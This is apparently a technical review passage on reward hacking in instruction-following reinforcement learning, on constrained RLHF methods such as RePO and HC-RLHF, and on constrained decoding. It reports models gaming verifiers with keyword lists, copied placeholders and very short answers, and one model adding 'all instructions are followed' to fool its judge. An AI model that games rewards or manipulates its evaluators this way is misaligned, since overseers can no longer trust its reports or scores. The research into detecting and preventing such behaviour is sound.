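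The bonus leaves some incentive to cheat, since a proper answer that meets only one of the two requirements earns 0.6, less than the keyword list does. It mainly favors proper answers over others that meet the same number of requirements. Even a tiny bonus can do this, because GRPO magnifies small reward differences when every answer in a group meets all the requirements. This probably explains why bonuses from 0.001 to 1.0 all preserved quality in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

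The table shows why both bounds matter. All the figures are for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training reward | Compliance rate | Quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
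| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the model again learned to give very short answers. Without the upper bound, its answers became longer and more predictable. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, was a poor substitute. When the penalty was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the compliance rate rose only to 23.00%.

Across five configurations, CALIF averaged 34.64% compliance and a quality score of 4.59. It kept 7.7 of the 18 points of compliance that verifier rewards alone had added. Some of the lost compliance was worth little to users. When training on the verifier alone made a failing answer pass, the answer's quality fell by 2.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for CALIF.

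The benefit extended to requirements that a program can't check. On three benchmarks that use written criteria, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier rewards alone did so in 14. But CALIF relies on the starting model to already answer the request well. It also gives no reward to an answer that is more predictable than the starting model's, even if that answer is better.

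### Judging the answer as well as the requirement

Other remedies use a second model to judge whether an answer does the task. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* adds a preference model, trained to predict which answers people like. Answers that meet no requirement get no adjustment. Answers that meet at least one gain 1 point if the preference model scores them above 7 and lose 0.5 otherwise. If there is a single requirement worth 1 point, a good answer that complies earns 2, a poor one that complies earns 0.5, and any answer that does not comply earns 0.

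This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so the model lost about three quarters of the improvement from verifier rewards. CALIF reached 29.78 from the same Tülu 3 starting model. The two studies used different training settings, but these figures suggest that CALIF's main advantage is lower resource use rather than better compliance. It needs no separate preference model, only one extra pass through the starting model for each answer.

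*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made the second judgment a strict condition. In its IntentCheck, a language model works out what the user wants and decides whether the answer provides it. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes this check and meets every requirement, and 0 otherwise. For example, a prompt might ask for a blog title in double angle brackets and show the word "title" in such brackets as an example. A model that copies the example passes a program's check for brackets but fails IntentCheck.

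Guo and colleagues also wrote trap instructions, called trip wires, to measure how often a model cheats. Programs search the answers for copied placeholders, lists of dummy items, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The results never affect the reward, so training can't teach the model to avoid detection. IntentCheck cut the cheating rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When they trained a model using only programs that checked requirements, the rate peaked at 65.74%, and a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

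A version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than all four models trained with it, which scored 80.2% to 87.4%. It also cheated more, so judging by compliance alone would favor the wrong model. The trip wires detect only the four patterns that Guo and colleagues anticipated, so a model with a low measured cheating rate may still be cheating in another way.

*VerIF* uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check content and style. A preliminary test measured how often each verifier could identify which of two answers followed the instructions better. When the answers differed in a requirement a program could check, the programs were right for 60.6% of pairs and the reasoning model for 31.5%. When they differed in content or style, the model was right for 48.1% and the programs for 13.2%.

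The method preserved general abilities better than training on programs alone did in the Tülu 3 experiment. One model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and another's fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. This is probably because about 78% of the requirements in the training data concerned content or style, so a bare list of keywords could not earn much reward. But the method averages the results of the program checks and the model's judgment instead of requiring an answer to pass both, so an answer that passes only the program checks still earns half the reward. The checks also took about 80% of each training step's time when a 32-billion-parameter model did the judging.

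Goldstein and colleagues go further and make the task itself a set of requirements. The task in their training prompts is to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. The requirements specify what each section must discuss and its language or keywords, and a language model checks each section's content separately. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer that scored at least 0.8 had fewer than 30 words. These tasks require longer texts than IFTrain's, which may account for some of this difference. Answers also did not collapse after training on a version without outlines, which is closer in form to IFTrain.

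This protection also limited improvement in compliance with unfamiliar requirements. After 180 steps, the IFBench score had risen only from 27.0 to 27.8, compared with 43.0 for training on IFTrain. The judge was also lenient. Human annotators found that 78 of 305 sampled texts did not meet the stated requirement, but the judge accepted 45 of them.

### Whether patching can end

Each of Chan and colleagues' patches blocks one exploit. The constraint against "but" doesn't prevent other small edits that lower density, such as replacing "the" with "a". A list of such edits would be endless, and researchers can add one only after noticing it in the outputs.

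A model that judges the whole answer can catch many exploits at once, including some that nobody has listed, but the model in training can learn to exploit the judge too. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which caused the judge to score them too highly. The researchers added two criteria to check for such tricks, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

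Checking outputs more accurately does not help if the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training on rubrics, lists of criteria that a verifier model checks one by one. Even with a stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained model had improved mainly on criteria for whether something is present, such as completeness.

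The way a reward combines its criteria can also create exploits. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on medical questions could miss the most important decision and make up the points with unrequested advice. Its rubric score rose, but by doctors' criteria its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that each group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording.

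*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a more general approach and removes a random selection of rubric criteria at every training step. A fixed template that exploits a few criteria is then rewarded less reliably, which makes both known and unknown exploits harder to learn. However, the method can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

Patching can therefore stop for a particular model and task once independent checks find no more problems, but there is no general point at which a measured reward becomes safe to maximize. The checks have to stay out of the reward, as Guo and colleagues' trip wires do, because the reward does not reveal these problems. In Goldstein and colleagues' run on IFTrain, the reward had already reached its maximum by step 180, when 28.5% of answers scored high with fewer than 30 words. That share had risen to 38% by step 390.

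## What a trained constraint promises about a single output

A constrained Markov decision process limits the average cost over many outputs, so a model can meet the constraint and still write a longer summary for a user who asks for at most 50 words. This can happen even if the cost measures exactly what the user wants and leaves the model nothing to exploit.

### How an average hides violations

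Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, illustrate the problem with two prompts. The model's answers have costs of −10 and 5, and any answer with a cost above zero is unsafe. The average cost of −2.5 meets a threshold of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

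Length limits have the same weakness if the cost can be negative. Chan and colleagues first explain their framework with a cost equal to the summary's length minus the limit. With a limit of 20 words, summaries of 10 and 28 words have costs of −10 and 8. The average is −1, so the constraint holds even though one summary is eight words too long.

A learned multiplier does not correct this, because it can fall to zero once the average cost is below the threshold, and the cost then no longer affects training. Peng and colleagues observed this with Safe RLHF, which limits the average learned cost. They trained Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, on prompts where its average cost was already below the threshold but nearly half its answers were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

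### Costs that are never negative

When the threshold is zero, only outputs with negative costs can offset a violation. If no cost can be negative, the average is zero only when every cost is zero, so the constraint requires every output the model could produce to comply. The length and copy-rate costs that Chan and colleagues used in their experiments cannot be negative, because they count the bins between request and output. In theory, these average constraints are therefore per-output constraints.

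Their entity constraint, by contrast, requires an average QA-F1 of 0.9, so nine perfect summaries can offset one that answers no question. A cost of max(0, 0.9 − QA-F1) with a threshold of zero would prevent this. LACONIC clips the cost in its reward but not in its multiplier update, so its token budget remains an average limit.

### Why a sampling model cannot reach zero

The following argument is a derivation from how language models compute probabilities, not an experimental result. A model gives every token i a score zᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax:

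pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token, and therefore every possible text, has a probability above zero. That includes a 90-word summary in response to a request for 33 to 37 words. (Rounding in the computer can turn an extremely small probability into zero, but this does not affect violations that are likely enough to matter.)

If a violation has probability v and a cost of at least 0.1, the average cost is at least 0.1v. This average can come very close to zero, but no setting of the model's parameters makes it exactly zero.

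When the threshold is zero and the cost is never negative, the multiplier cannot fall, and remaining violations keep raising it. When Chan and colleagues trained the pointer-generator to control length, its multipliers were still rising after about 35 checkpoints, spaced 4,000 training iterations apart.

The rise slows as violations become rarer. Suppose training includes a KL penalty with weight β, every violation has the same cost c, and the violation rate without a cost penalty is a small number v₀. The best policy for a multiplier λ then has a violation rate of about v₀ exp(−λc/β). If the policy keeps up with the multiplier, then after t updates with step size η:

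λ ≈ (β/c) × log(1 + ηc²v₀t/β)

The logarithm has no upper limit, so the multiplier never converges. With β = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the multiplier rises by about 1.15 with each tenfold reduction in violations, and each reduction takes about ten times as many updates as the one before. Chan and colleagues did not use a KL term, so the formula does not describe their curves exactly, but it shows why the last few violations take so many updates to remove.

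### What greedy and truncated sampling change

The argument assumes that the system samples from all tokens. Greedy decoding always produces the same output for a given prompt, so it either complies every time or never does. Suppose a summary has reached its limit of 37 words, and the next token is the end marker with probability 0.6 or another word with probability 0.4. Sampling exceeds the limit 40% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. If the probabilities are swapped, sampling exceeds it 60% of the time, and greedy decoding always does.

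Truncated sampling sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. One common rule keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Suppose a summary has reached its length limit. If the end marker has a probability of 0.95, this rule removes every other token, and the summary cannot exceed the limit. At 0.6, at least one other token remains, so a violation is still possible. At 0.05, the rule may remove the end marker and make a violation certain. Because truncation depends only on token probabilities, it helps when the model already tends to comply but can make violations more likely when it doesn't.

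Constrained training usually samples from the model's full probability distribution. Switching to greedy or truncated sampling afterward produces a different policy from the one whose constraint cost was measured in training, so developers should test compliance using the decoding settings they will deploy.

### Other reasons for violations

Training estimates the average cost from samples, which seldom include rare violations. If one output in 1,000 violates the requirement, a batch of 128 contains no violation 88% of the time. Training can also end before the constraint holds, as it did for DistilGPT2, which missed three in ten length requests despite a threshold of zero. Compliance on the training prompts may not carry over to other prompts. LACONIC's outputs exceeded their budgets by 23% to 64% on test problems.

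The cost can be wrong, especially when a model computes it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers with human safety labels. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. They attribute such errors partly to training on comparisons, which gives the less harmless of two safe answers a higher cost, sometimes above zero. When they instead trained a classifier on the same data with "safe" and "unsafe" labels, it flagged only 22 safe answers but missed eight unsafe ones. A policy with zero cost under this classifier could therefore still produce some unsafe text.

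This problem affects entity coverage, because QA-F1 depends on a model's answers, but it has little effect on length and copy rate, which a program can compute exactly.

### RePO: penalizing each violation

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces the cost c with max(0, c). In the two-prompt example, the rectified costs average 2.5, so the penalty still applies. For safe answers, training uses only the reward. For unsafe ones, it weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ), apart from separate scale factors. The penalty weight λ rises with every violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

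Their theorem concerns the ideal version without a cap. It proves that limiting every answer is equivalent to this problem:

max over policies of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of (average reward − β × KL − λ × average rectified cost) ]

Raising λ can make the score of a policy with any chance of a violation as low as one likes, while a policy with no such chance has zero penalty at any λ. The theorem therefore covers every answer, but the softmax argument limits its practical value. When a model samples from all tokens and some possible answer is unsafe, no policy satisfies the constraint, and neither version of the problem has a solution. Peng and colleagues also note that strict limits may leave no policy that satisfies them with a margin, so the usual proof of a zero duality gap does not apply.

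The cap on λ, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2 3B, makes the method workable. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO trains with a large fixed penalty on each violation. At 15, the cost already has 15/16 of the weight, so a higher cap would change little.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
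| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, Llama's average cost was well below zero even though 23% of its answers were unsafe, which shows how little an average can reveal. RePO reduced this share to 8.5%, and its answers also scored slightly higher for helpfulness on the reward model than the starting model's. The lower figures in the last column reflect both a change of judge, to GPT-4o, and a change to mostly different, deliberately risky prompts.

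RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. For Llama, RePO's policy step size was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released. Given the evidence on compensation, rectification probably explains much of the improvement, but these figures don't establish how much.

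Rectification would not change how Chan and colleagues' method handles length and copy rate, because the costs for those two attributes are never negative. It would matter for the entity constraint and for any length cost that rewards being under the limit.

### "Certifiable" training with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues return to a fixed penalty weight and maximize:

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

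Here d is the threshold. RePO clips each cost before averaging, while this formula averages before clipping. With costs of −10 and 5 and a threshold of zero, this formula gives a penalty of zero. Pandit and colleagues say that they enforce safety on average and not for each sample.

Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between −R and R, and that λ is at least R/ε for a chosen tolerance ε. The best policy for the formula then exceeds the threshold by at most ε on average and earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy. For example, if R is 1 and ε is 0.01, λ must be at least 100.

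The proof works only if the best compliant policy has a non-negative average reward, which the stated conditions don't ensure. Doubling λ to 2R/ε fixes this. A policy that exceeds the threshold by more than ε then scores below R − 2R = −R, while a compliant policy scores at least −R. Even then, the result applies only if training finds the exact optimum.

The theorem also shows roughly how large a weight such a guarantee would need for length. Chan and colleagues' length cost is never negative and has a threshold of zero, so the clipping has no effect and the formula becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. If 1% of summaries miss by one bin, the average cost is 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an average cost of about that level would require a weight of 1,000, compared with the 0.4 that worked best in their tuning. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which violating the constraint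 could raise the reward by its full range, so a much smaller weight can work well in practice.

Pandit and colleagues also chose a moderate weight by experiment instead of calculating it from R. A weight of 30 moved every answer into the region that their cost model rates as safe, but made many answers less helpful. In a separate comparison, they changed the cost model and the training objective independently, and had people judge the answers:

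| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new, more accurate classifier alone added 11.3 points of safety, the new objective alone added 6.3, and the two together added 29.6. The new objective was therefore much more useful when combined with the more accurate classifier. Even the best version gave unsafe answers 6.4% of the time, so "certifiable" does not mean that a user can rely on any particular answer.

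### A multiplier for each training example

A single multiplier gives the constraint the same weight on easy and hard examples. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier, which rises as long as that example breaks its limit. The method also adds a squared penalty, because multipliers alone can fail to find the right solution for a neural network. A variant lets individual limits loosen, with a penalty for loosening them, so that a few impossible or mislabeled examples do not dominate training.

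These limits apply to the probabilities the model assigns, not to the outputs it samples. For example, the probability of a given refusal must exceed a set level for every harmful request in the training data. A softmax model can meet this limit because the required probability is high but below 1. But if the level is 0.95, the model could still write something else up to one time in twenty.

The table shows the average constraint value for the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

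| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages by relevance | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding whether to use a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the ranking task, Hounie and colleagues tried tightening the average limit and raising the fixed penalty, but neither achieved the same result. Large violations remained in both cases, although the higher penalty reduced moderate ones. The model with a limit on each example refused every harmful request in one held-out set, and a classifier rated 96% of its answers harmless in another.

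Hounie and colleagues show that the training problem with adjustable limits has no duality gap under mild conditions, but they leave open how closely violations on new examples must match those in training. They also did not test the length of generated text. Their ranking task favored shorter passages, but brevity was the objective in that task and relevance was the constraint.

Separate multipliers would suit copy rate well. Requests for the least copying were too rare in CNN/DailyMail to raise the average cost much, but with separate multipliers the penalty on them would keep growing however rare they were. One multiplier for each of the three copy-rate bins might be enough, and would be less noisy than one for each article.

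### HC-RLHF: a test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to constrained training. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains a candidate model under a stricter constraint than the user requested, to improve its chances of passing. Finally, the candidate answers the m held-out prompts, and a program computes an upper bound on the average cost:

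upper bound = mean cost + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the permitted error probability δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large test, t is about 1.28. If the bound is at or below the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model, and the developer might keep the old one.

Under the theorem, the whole procedure returns a model whose average cost exceeds the threshold with probability at most δ. This assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken if users start to phrase harmful requests differently.

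The guarantee covers the average learned cost, so low-cost answers can still offset high-cost ones. Suppose 4,000 test answers have a mean cost of −5 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the mean is −5 + 1.28 × 10 / 63.2 = −4.8, so the model easily passes a threshold of zero. But if the costs are normally distributed, 31% of the answers have costs above zero. A larger test would make the bound more precise without changing that share.

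In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the constraint. In a single comparison at five thresholds, its models met all five and Safe RLHF's met three. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 of 100 cases and less helpful in 30.

The guarantee covers one run of the procedure. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, the probability of accepting an unsafe model can grow with each attempt. With δ = 0.1 and ten independent attempts, it could reach 65%.

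Later methods strengthen the constraint in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy used during training, not only the final one, to meet the constraints. This matters when people interact with the model while it is still learning.

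For length or copy rate, a developer could set the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is the violation rate. The formula above would then be unsafe, because even a test of ten outputs with no violations would give a mean and standard deviation of zero, and therefore an upper bound of zero. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a bound for costs with a limited range, which avoids this error. A more precise calculation exists for pass-or-fail results.

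### What a clean test establishes

If each output violates the requirement with probability p, the probability of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A developer who sees no violations in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. That allows up to roughly 10,000 violations in a million outputs. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. A model that violates the constraint in one of every 1,000 outputs on average has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a violation.

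A quick approximation for the bound is 3/n:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

HC-RLHF had no failures in 30 trials, which is barely enough to support its promised failure rate of at most 10%, and the trials were not fully independent because they reused data. All 50 of GPT-6 Astra's operational briefs stayed under a 3,000-word cap, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate if the briefs count as independent trials.

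One of Chan and colleagues' results supports a much stronger claim. When they requested close copying on CNN/DailyMail, the constrained pointer-generator met the request for all 11,490 test articles. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.026%, or about 260 violations per million similar articles. This request was easy, since the same model had met it 99.85% of the time before constrained training.

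Large tests are easy to run for length and copy rate because a program can check millions of outputs. They are harder for entity coverage or harmful content, where a reliable check may need human readers. If the checker misses some violations, the bound covers only those it can detect.

The test prompts must also resemble the ones users will send. Three hundred samples for one article are weak evidence about other articles, and the overall rate can be good even when one kind of request nearly always fails. The constrained DistilGPT2 almost never met requests for the least copying on CNN/DailyMail. If users made the three copy-rate requests in the same proportions as the training summaries, its overall compliance rate would still be about 74%. A developer who wants a 1% bound on the failure rate for each kind of request needs about 300 trials without a failure for each one, or 3,000 for ten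 length bins.

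## Checking and enforcing a requirement during generation

Some violations remain after training because a model that samples from all tokens can produce any text. The software around the model can catch a violation before the user sees it, or stop the model from writing it.

### Checking and resampling

The simplest method is to generate an output, check it with a program, and try again if it fails. Chan and colleagues' constrained DistilGPT2 met 70.13% of length requests. If every draw complies with that probability, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of five complies is:

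1 − (1 − 0.7013)⁵ = 0.9976

The system can stop at the first draw that meets the requirement, so it needs about 1.4 draws on average. If it withholds the output when all five draws fail, it never delivers text that violates the requirement, but about one request in 420 gets no answer.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to comply on every article, whereas 70.13% is an average. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for k draws, where pᵢ is the compliance rate on prompt i:

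success rate = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If a model complies 70% of the time on average, the chance that at least one of five draws complies is at most 99.76%, and any variation in compliance between prompts lowers it. Suppose the model complies 97% of the time on 72% of articles and 1% of the time on the rest. The average is still about 70%, but five draws produce a compliant output for only 73% of articles, and fifty draws for 83%.

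*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes how slowly extra draws reduce the failure rate when compliance rates vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution. The distribution's parameter α is small when many prompts have compliance rates near zero. After many draws, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/α) times as many draws, or 4 times as many at α = 0.5 and 32 times at α = 0.2. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this pattern appears only if some prompts have success rates close to zero. Slow improvement is therefore a sign that the model almost never complies on some prompts.

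Resampling also depends on how much the drafts vary in the attribute being controlled. Retkowski and Waibel generate up to eight summaries and keep the one closest to the requested length. With a plain request for 50 words, the standard deviation of the lengths was 11 words at a low sampling temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) and 24 at a high one. When they also began the model's answer with a restatement of the request, the standard deviation was about 5. Small variation helps if the average length is on target, but if the model consistently writes too much or too little, resampling is unlikely to produce a summary of the right length.

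Checking outputs can improve control beyond what training achieves. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types* (2024), filtering several samples by length reduced the length error both for models trained only on examples and for models also trained with reinforcement learning.

The check has to work without a human-written reference summary, because a new article doesn't have one. A program can count words from the output alone and compute the copy rate from the output and the article. But Chan and colleagues' main entity score takes its questions from the reference summary, so a deployed system cannot use it. The system could instead check for the requested name or build questions from the article's sentences, though such questions favor summaries that copy the article. The rule against a misplaced "but" also needs a reference summary, so a system that resamples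 until the copy rate is right could select the false contrasts that the rule discouraged in training.

### Blocking tokens that break the requirement

Constrained decoding prevents violations while the model generates text. At each step, a program masks the forbidden tokens, which means it sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. For a request of 33 to 37 words, the program blocks the end marker until the model has written 33 words, and stops the text after 37. This guarantees the right length, but the last sentence may be incomplete, and a model that would have stopped after 20 words has to write 13 more.

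To enforce required words, the program must track which ones the text already contains. It can use a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that must contain "cat" and "politician" before it ends. The states record whether the text has neither word, one of them or both, and whether it has ended correctly or too early. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so a text with neither word needs at least five more tokens to end correctly.

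Suppose the limit is seven tokens:

| Text added | Required words found | Tokens left | Minimum still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | neither | 7 | 5 |
| The | neither | 6 | 5 |
| old | neither | 5 | 5 |
| cat | "cat" | 4 | 4 |
| politician | both | 1 | 1 |
| end marker | both | 0 | 0 |

The program blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to meet the requirement. After "old", the remaining tokens are just enough, so it allows only "cat" or the first piece of "politician". The result, "The old cat politician", meets the requirement but is not a sentence. A higher token limit would leave room for a sentence, but the mask does not make the model start one in time.

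Collura and colleagues therefore encourage the required words earlier. Their program keeps several partial texts at once and raises the scores of tokens that bring a text closer to completion. The strength of this push is:

α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, (minimum needed / tokens left)^γ)

With α_min = 0.5, γ = 1 and a minimum of five tokens, the strength rises from 0.55 with 50 tokens left to 0.75 with ten left and 1 with five left. The method provably produces a compliant text whenever one fits within the limit.

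Pushing a model to include required words can damage the text. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 include five unrelated words in 90 tokens. They raised the scores of those words and of words with similar meanings, blocked the end marker until all five had appeared, and forced in any still missing near the end. Every required word appeared, but perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text less predictable, rose from 35 without control to 58 with a mild initial push on the scores and 236 with a push four times as strong. When the required words came from a real news article, however, evaluators found the controlled text about as fluent as ordinary GPT-2 text and better overall. The damage seems to depend largely on how well the required words suit the text.

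Automata can guarantee length limits, required and forbidden words, word order and data formats. They could also limit copying. If a program blocks every word that would complete a four-word sequence from the article, no extractive fragment can exceed three words. Density is then at most 3, which rules out Chan and colleagues' bin for close copying. But the model could still copy nearly word for word by making small changes, such as replacing "the" with "a", because the guarantee covers only what the program measures. An automaton can also ensure that a name appears, but not that the sentence about it is true.

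### Correcting the distortion

Masking also changes which compliant texts the model tends to write. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, illustrate this with a model that writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output must contain exactly one 1, so the valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. But the mask allows either first digit, so half the outputs begin with 1, and the only valid output that begins with 1 is 100. It therefore gets a probability of 1/2, while 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. In a similar example in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one string gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

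Resampling has no such bias. It would give each valid output a probability of 1/3, but it would discard five of every eight drafts.

To remove the bias from constrained decoding, the program has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text will meet the requirement if the model continues normally from there. In the example, this chance is 1/2 if the first digit is 0 and 1/4 if it is 1. The products are 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to the correct probabilities, 2/3 and 1/3.

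Calculating the exact chance that real text will meet a requirement would mean covering an enormous number of continuations. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) estimates this chance with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model trained on the language model's outputs. The simpler model predicts each token from a hidden state that depends only on the previous hidden state, so a program can efficiently add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. When the text had to end with "in the park", a tool that only masked tokens attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while the paper's system, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

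Zhang and colleagues applied Ctrl-G to TULU2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had it continue stories or fill gaps in them. Most requests specified key phrases, a length range of up to 32 words, or both. People who did not know the requirements rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

| System | Continuing: compliance, quality | Filling gaps: compliance, quality |
|---|---|---|
| TULU2 alone | 23%, 3.83 | 12%, 2.71 |
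| GPT-4 | 57%, 4.40 | 36%, 3.44 |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 100%, 4.08 | 100%, 3.67 |

Newer models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did, but Ctrl-G's compliance does not depend on that ability. Its quality scores fell only slightly when requests included both key phrases and a length, from 4.13 to 3.96 for continuing text and from 3.77 to 3.59 for filling gaps. Every system generated 128 samples per request and returned the most probable one, so these scores reflect selection as well as guidance.

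Common masking tools allow any token that could still lead to a valid ending, however long that would take, so the text can reach its token limit unfinished. Dang and colleagues address this with a stricter mask that takes into account how many tokens remain. In a test where Llama 3.1 8B had to write requests to other software in JSON, 95.4% of outputs were valid with ordinary masking and 100% with the stricter mask. Ordinary masking added 8% to generation time and the stricter mask added 10%. Adding a hidden Markov model made generation take 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as it did without constraints.

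The slower method isn't always worth the extra time. Dang and colleagues generated several texts in parallel and repeatedly replaced the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. With eight texts, the accuracy of database queries was 67.2% with ordinary masking, 69.0% with the stricter mask and 69.1% with the hidden Markov model. With only one text, the hidden Markov model lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%.

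### Telling the model how much it has written

A model could end its text more naturally if it could track how much room was left. Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested this ability in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (January 2026). They had three models summarize US government reports, then asked each model to estimate the length of its own summaries. The errors grew with summary length. Llama 3.1 8B estimated words better than tokens, and it also met word targets more accurately than token targets. This correlation does not prove that poor counting causes missed targets, but the next experiment tests this more directly.

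In that experiment, a program pauses the model after each sentence, counts the words or tokens so far, and inserts the count in a short tag, which the prompt explains. The model then continues. Unlike prompted revision, this lets the model adjust before it has finished. The table shows results before and after Xiao and colleagues added the feedback, for targets of 100 to 400 words. DeepSeek-V3 judged the quality.

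| Model | Average error in words | Within 10 words of target | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 → 32.0 | 8.3% → 38.5% | 4.95 → 4.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 → 21.2 | 6.1% → 47.5% | 4.95 → 4.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 → 16.2 | 14.3% → 43.2% | 4.81 → 4.72 |

The error fell by at least half for every model, with little loss of quality. But even with feedback on the word count, more than half the summaries missed the target by over ten words.

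Feedback can also make results worse. With feedback on token targets, Qwen3-4B came within ten tokens of the target almost twice as often, but its average error rose from 58.2 to 61.3 tokens, so some of its misses must have become much larger. On general questions with token targets, feedback lowered Qwen3-8B's quality score from 7.83 to 6.78 and did not reduce its error. Adding one worked example to the prompt while keeping the feedback restored the quality score to 7.83 and cut the error from 61.0 to 10.3 tokens.

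It also matters where the program inserts the count. An earlier method, Markergen, puts counts inside sentences, and Llama scored only 3.54 for quality with it on the word-length task. Xiao and colleagues' method also used about a fifth as many tokens as Markergen. Its main drawback is that pausing after sentences disrupts the processing of requests in batches, which could slow a large service.

### LARA: applying the penalty without training

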